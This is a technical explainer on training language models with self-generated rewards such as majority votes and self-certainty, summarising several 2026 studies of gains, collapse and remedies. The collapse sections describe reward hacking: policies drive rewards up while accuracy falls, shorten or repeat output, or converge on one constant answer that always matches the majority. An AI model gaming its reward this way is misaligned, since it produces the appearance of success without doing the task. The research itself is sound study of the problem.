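
### How agreement feeds on itself

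A question with two possible answers shows what repeated majority rewards do. Suppose the policy answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that there are enough votes for A to win. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the best policy under this reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ that is measured from the current policy. If $p_k$ is the probability of A after $k$ rounds, then

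$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

With $\beta$ equal to 1, each round multiplies the odds of A by 2.72, so the probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92, 0.97 and 0.99 over four rounds. A real update moves the probability only part of that distance, but He and colleagues prove that it still approaches 1 if A keeps winning the vote and every update makes A more likely.

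The formula does not depend on whether A is right. Training raises accuracy on this question from 60% to almost 100% if A is right, and lowers it from 40% to almost zero if B is right. In both cases, a majority vote gives the same answer after training as before.

Measuring the penalty from the starting model would stop the probability at 0.80 in this example. But the penalty has to be strong, because with a coefficient of 0.04 the formula multiplies the odds by about 72 billion.

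A small vote can also go wrong by chance. With seven votes, B wins 29% of the time even though the policy prefers A. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates this sampling error from the bias that remains with unlimited votes. Its method makes smaller changes where the vote is less reliable, and matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. The bias is harder to deal with because a developer generally can't detect it without outside information.

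### When the gains turn into collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems. At first, rewarding agreement with the majority answer worked as well as or better than rewarding agreement with the true answer on three sets of test problems. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

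Training failed in different ways depending on which measure of the policy's confidence was rewarded. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy made the policy repeat itself. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority rewards.

The two-answer example doesn't fully explain these collapses. If the policy had settled on its first majority answer to each question, it would have been about as accurate as its original vote. But in one run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of correct rewards fell almost to zero within 200 updates. The policy must therefore have stopped giving the right answer even to questions where that answer had originally won the vote.

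Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions when rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers, then collapsed after about 500 updates as it converged on a single output. Under this reward, a policy that answers "0" to every question is always rewarded, because its answers always match the majority. The same policy would get almost no reward if the majority answers came from a fixed copy of the starting model.

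The size of the training set matters too. He and colleagues ran 600 updates on sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the policy exploited the reward. With 32 problems, the policy also stayed closer to the starting model, which suggests that it was mostly memorising individual answers. This may be why TTRL works on small test sets.

Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 training problems and found that majority rewards helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra mathematical training. Rewarding self-certainty led to a collapse in every setting, including with that model. The length of training may explain much of the apparent conflict with Intuitor's results. One pass through Intuitor's training problems took about 59 updates, while Rahman and colleagues ran nearly 500.

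The model's earlier training also makes a large difference. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written reasoning. Majority rewards then improved the model, but they didn't help when the fine-tuning examples contained only final solutions.

He and colleagues turned this dependence into a test for choosing a starting model. They train each candidate on majority rewards and record when fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from later training on true answers. The test needed less than a fifth of the tokens that full training runs would have used. (A developer needs some labelled problems to see when the rewards go wrong, although the paper describes the test as label-free.)

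### Why wrong votes can still help

Majority rewards sometimes correct a wrong majority answer, which can't happen in the two-answer example. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems it hadn't trained on. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only three of the 68 majority answers that had been right became wrong.

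Their explanation is that all questions share the same weights. In a batch of 64 or more, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's response to it, so a wrong vote on one question does little harm by itself. The harm depends on whether many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

Suppose a batch has 256 questions, and the correct update for each has a length of 1. Most of each update is specific to its question, but it has a component of length 0.15 in a direction shared by all the questions. These shared components add up to a length of 38. Suppose also that 77 votes are wrong, and each adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their total length is about $\sqrt{77}$, or 8.8. If they all point the same way, their total length is 77, twice that of the correct shared components.

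Wilson and colleagues measured the direction of each reward's average update on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the table, 1 means the same direction as training on true answers, 0 an unrelated direction, and −1 the opposite direction. The figures are corrected for sampling noise, and the correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Agreement with the true-answer update |
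|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, some reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, more reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Separate reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |

Reversing a fifth of the rewards at random left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share according to a rule about length almost destroyed it. In all five models tested, the majority reward's errors behaved like random ones. Self-certainty favours the same kind of text on every question, so its errors add up. Its agreement was only 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B.

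The current policy was a better source of votes than a frozen copy of the starting model. Although at step 20 its majority answers were right on only slightly more questions (35%, compared with 33% for the starting model), its votes produced 98% of the useful part of the update, compared with 63% for the starting model's votes.

These measurements leave out questions whose rollouts were all right or all wrong. True answers would give no signal on those questions, but a majority reward can still move the policy. Including them left the average direction of the update about the same, but the part pointing in other directions grew from 43% to 75% of the length of the true-answer update.

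The training runs lasted only 26 steps, so they don't contradict the later collapses. Errors from successive steps already added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so gains in this model family are weak evidence that the votes were informative.

### A vote taken before training

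A developer can avoid the feedback loop by taking the vote once, before training starts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they stored that answer as the key. Otherwise, the policy earned a reward only for saying "I don't know".

The stored votes worked almost as well as the real answer key. Averaged over two policies and three question sets, scores on new questions were 0.2 points out of 100 lower than with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 higher. The policies also refused to answer questions about only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known, compared with 82% and 98% after training with the strict judge.

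That average slightly overstates how well the vote did, because one of the three question sets has the faulty answer key, and the vote did better than the key there. On the other two sets, the vote scored 1.2 points lower on average.

Most of that shortfall came from Qwen on one set of trivia questions, where the vote scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Qwen was overconfident there, and its majority answer reached 50% accuracy only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Requiring 27 matching answers instead of 20 closed the gap. A developer therefore needs a small labelled sample to choose the cutoff, even though training uses no labels.

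The stored vote succeeded where Intuitor's frozen scorer failed, probably because the policy couldn't influence the vote. Adding text to a response might raise a frozen model's self-certainty score, but it can't change an answer chosen before training. Yue and Vance also used a fairly strong KL penalty and short answers, which left less room for the policy to drift.

### What a stronger teacher can add

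Much of the gain from self-teaching seems to come from making the policy's existing knowledge easier to use. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K accuracy from 0.2% to 71.1%, but the model is very unlikely to have learned grade-school mathematics from its own certainty. Before training, it wrote repetitive nonsense in response to the chat prompt, and training mostly stopped this.

TTRL shows a similar pattern. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71% of them, and its responses averaged 624 tokens. Its earlier failures probably came from not finishing or not stating its answer clearly, rather than from mistakes in the mathematics.

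Wilson and colleagues' results show more directly what true answers add. On MATH-500, 20 steps of training on majority rewards raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for true answers. The accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. Majority rewards therefore produced about 90% of the gain from true answers in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in voting accuracy.

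A stronger teacher should help most on questions the policy usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right. In the two-answer example, if B is right, the policy's own vote eliminates it, while a teacher that favors B makes it more likely. A stronger teacher should matter even more if the policy makes the same mistake on many questions, since those errors don't cancel within a batch. But if the policy never produces the right answer, even a better teacher can't reward it.

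The teacher has to be better than the policy on those questions. When Yue and Vance trained Llama on questions about well-known entities, the policy's own vote gave a score of 82.9, while the 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave at most 81.7 across the thresholds they tried. Averaged over both policies and all three question sets, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher than the policy's own vote. A judge that could see the reference answers scored 3.1 points higher on the two sets where they tested it.

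Outside information can come from a tool instead of a larger model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to check answers so that a popular wrong answer doesn't automatically win the vote. The policy can sometimes check its own answers if checking is easier than solving the problem. He and colleagues tested this on puzzles whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Qwen3-1.7B judged its own solutions, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

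Before paying for a teacher, a developer can compare its answers with the policy's majority answers on a small labelled sample, focusing on the cases where they disagree. If the teacher is right in 60 of 100 disagreements and the policy in 20, the teacher can add useful information. If each is right in 40, the policy's majority vote is probably just as good and costs much less.
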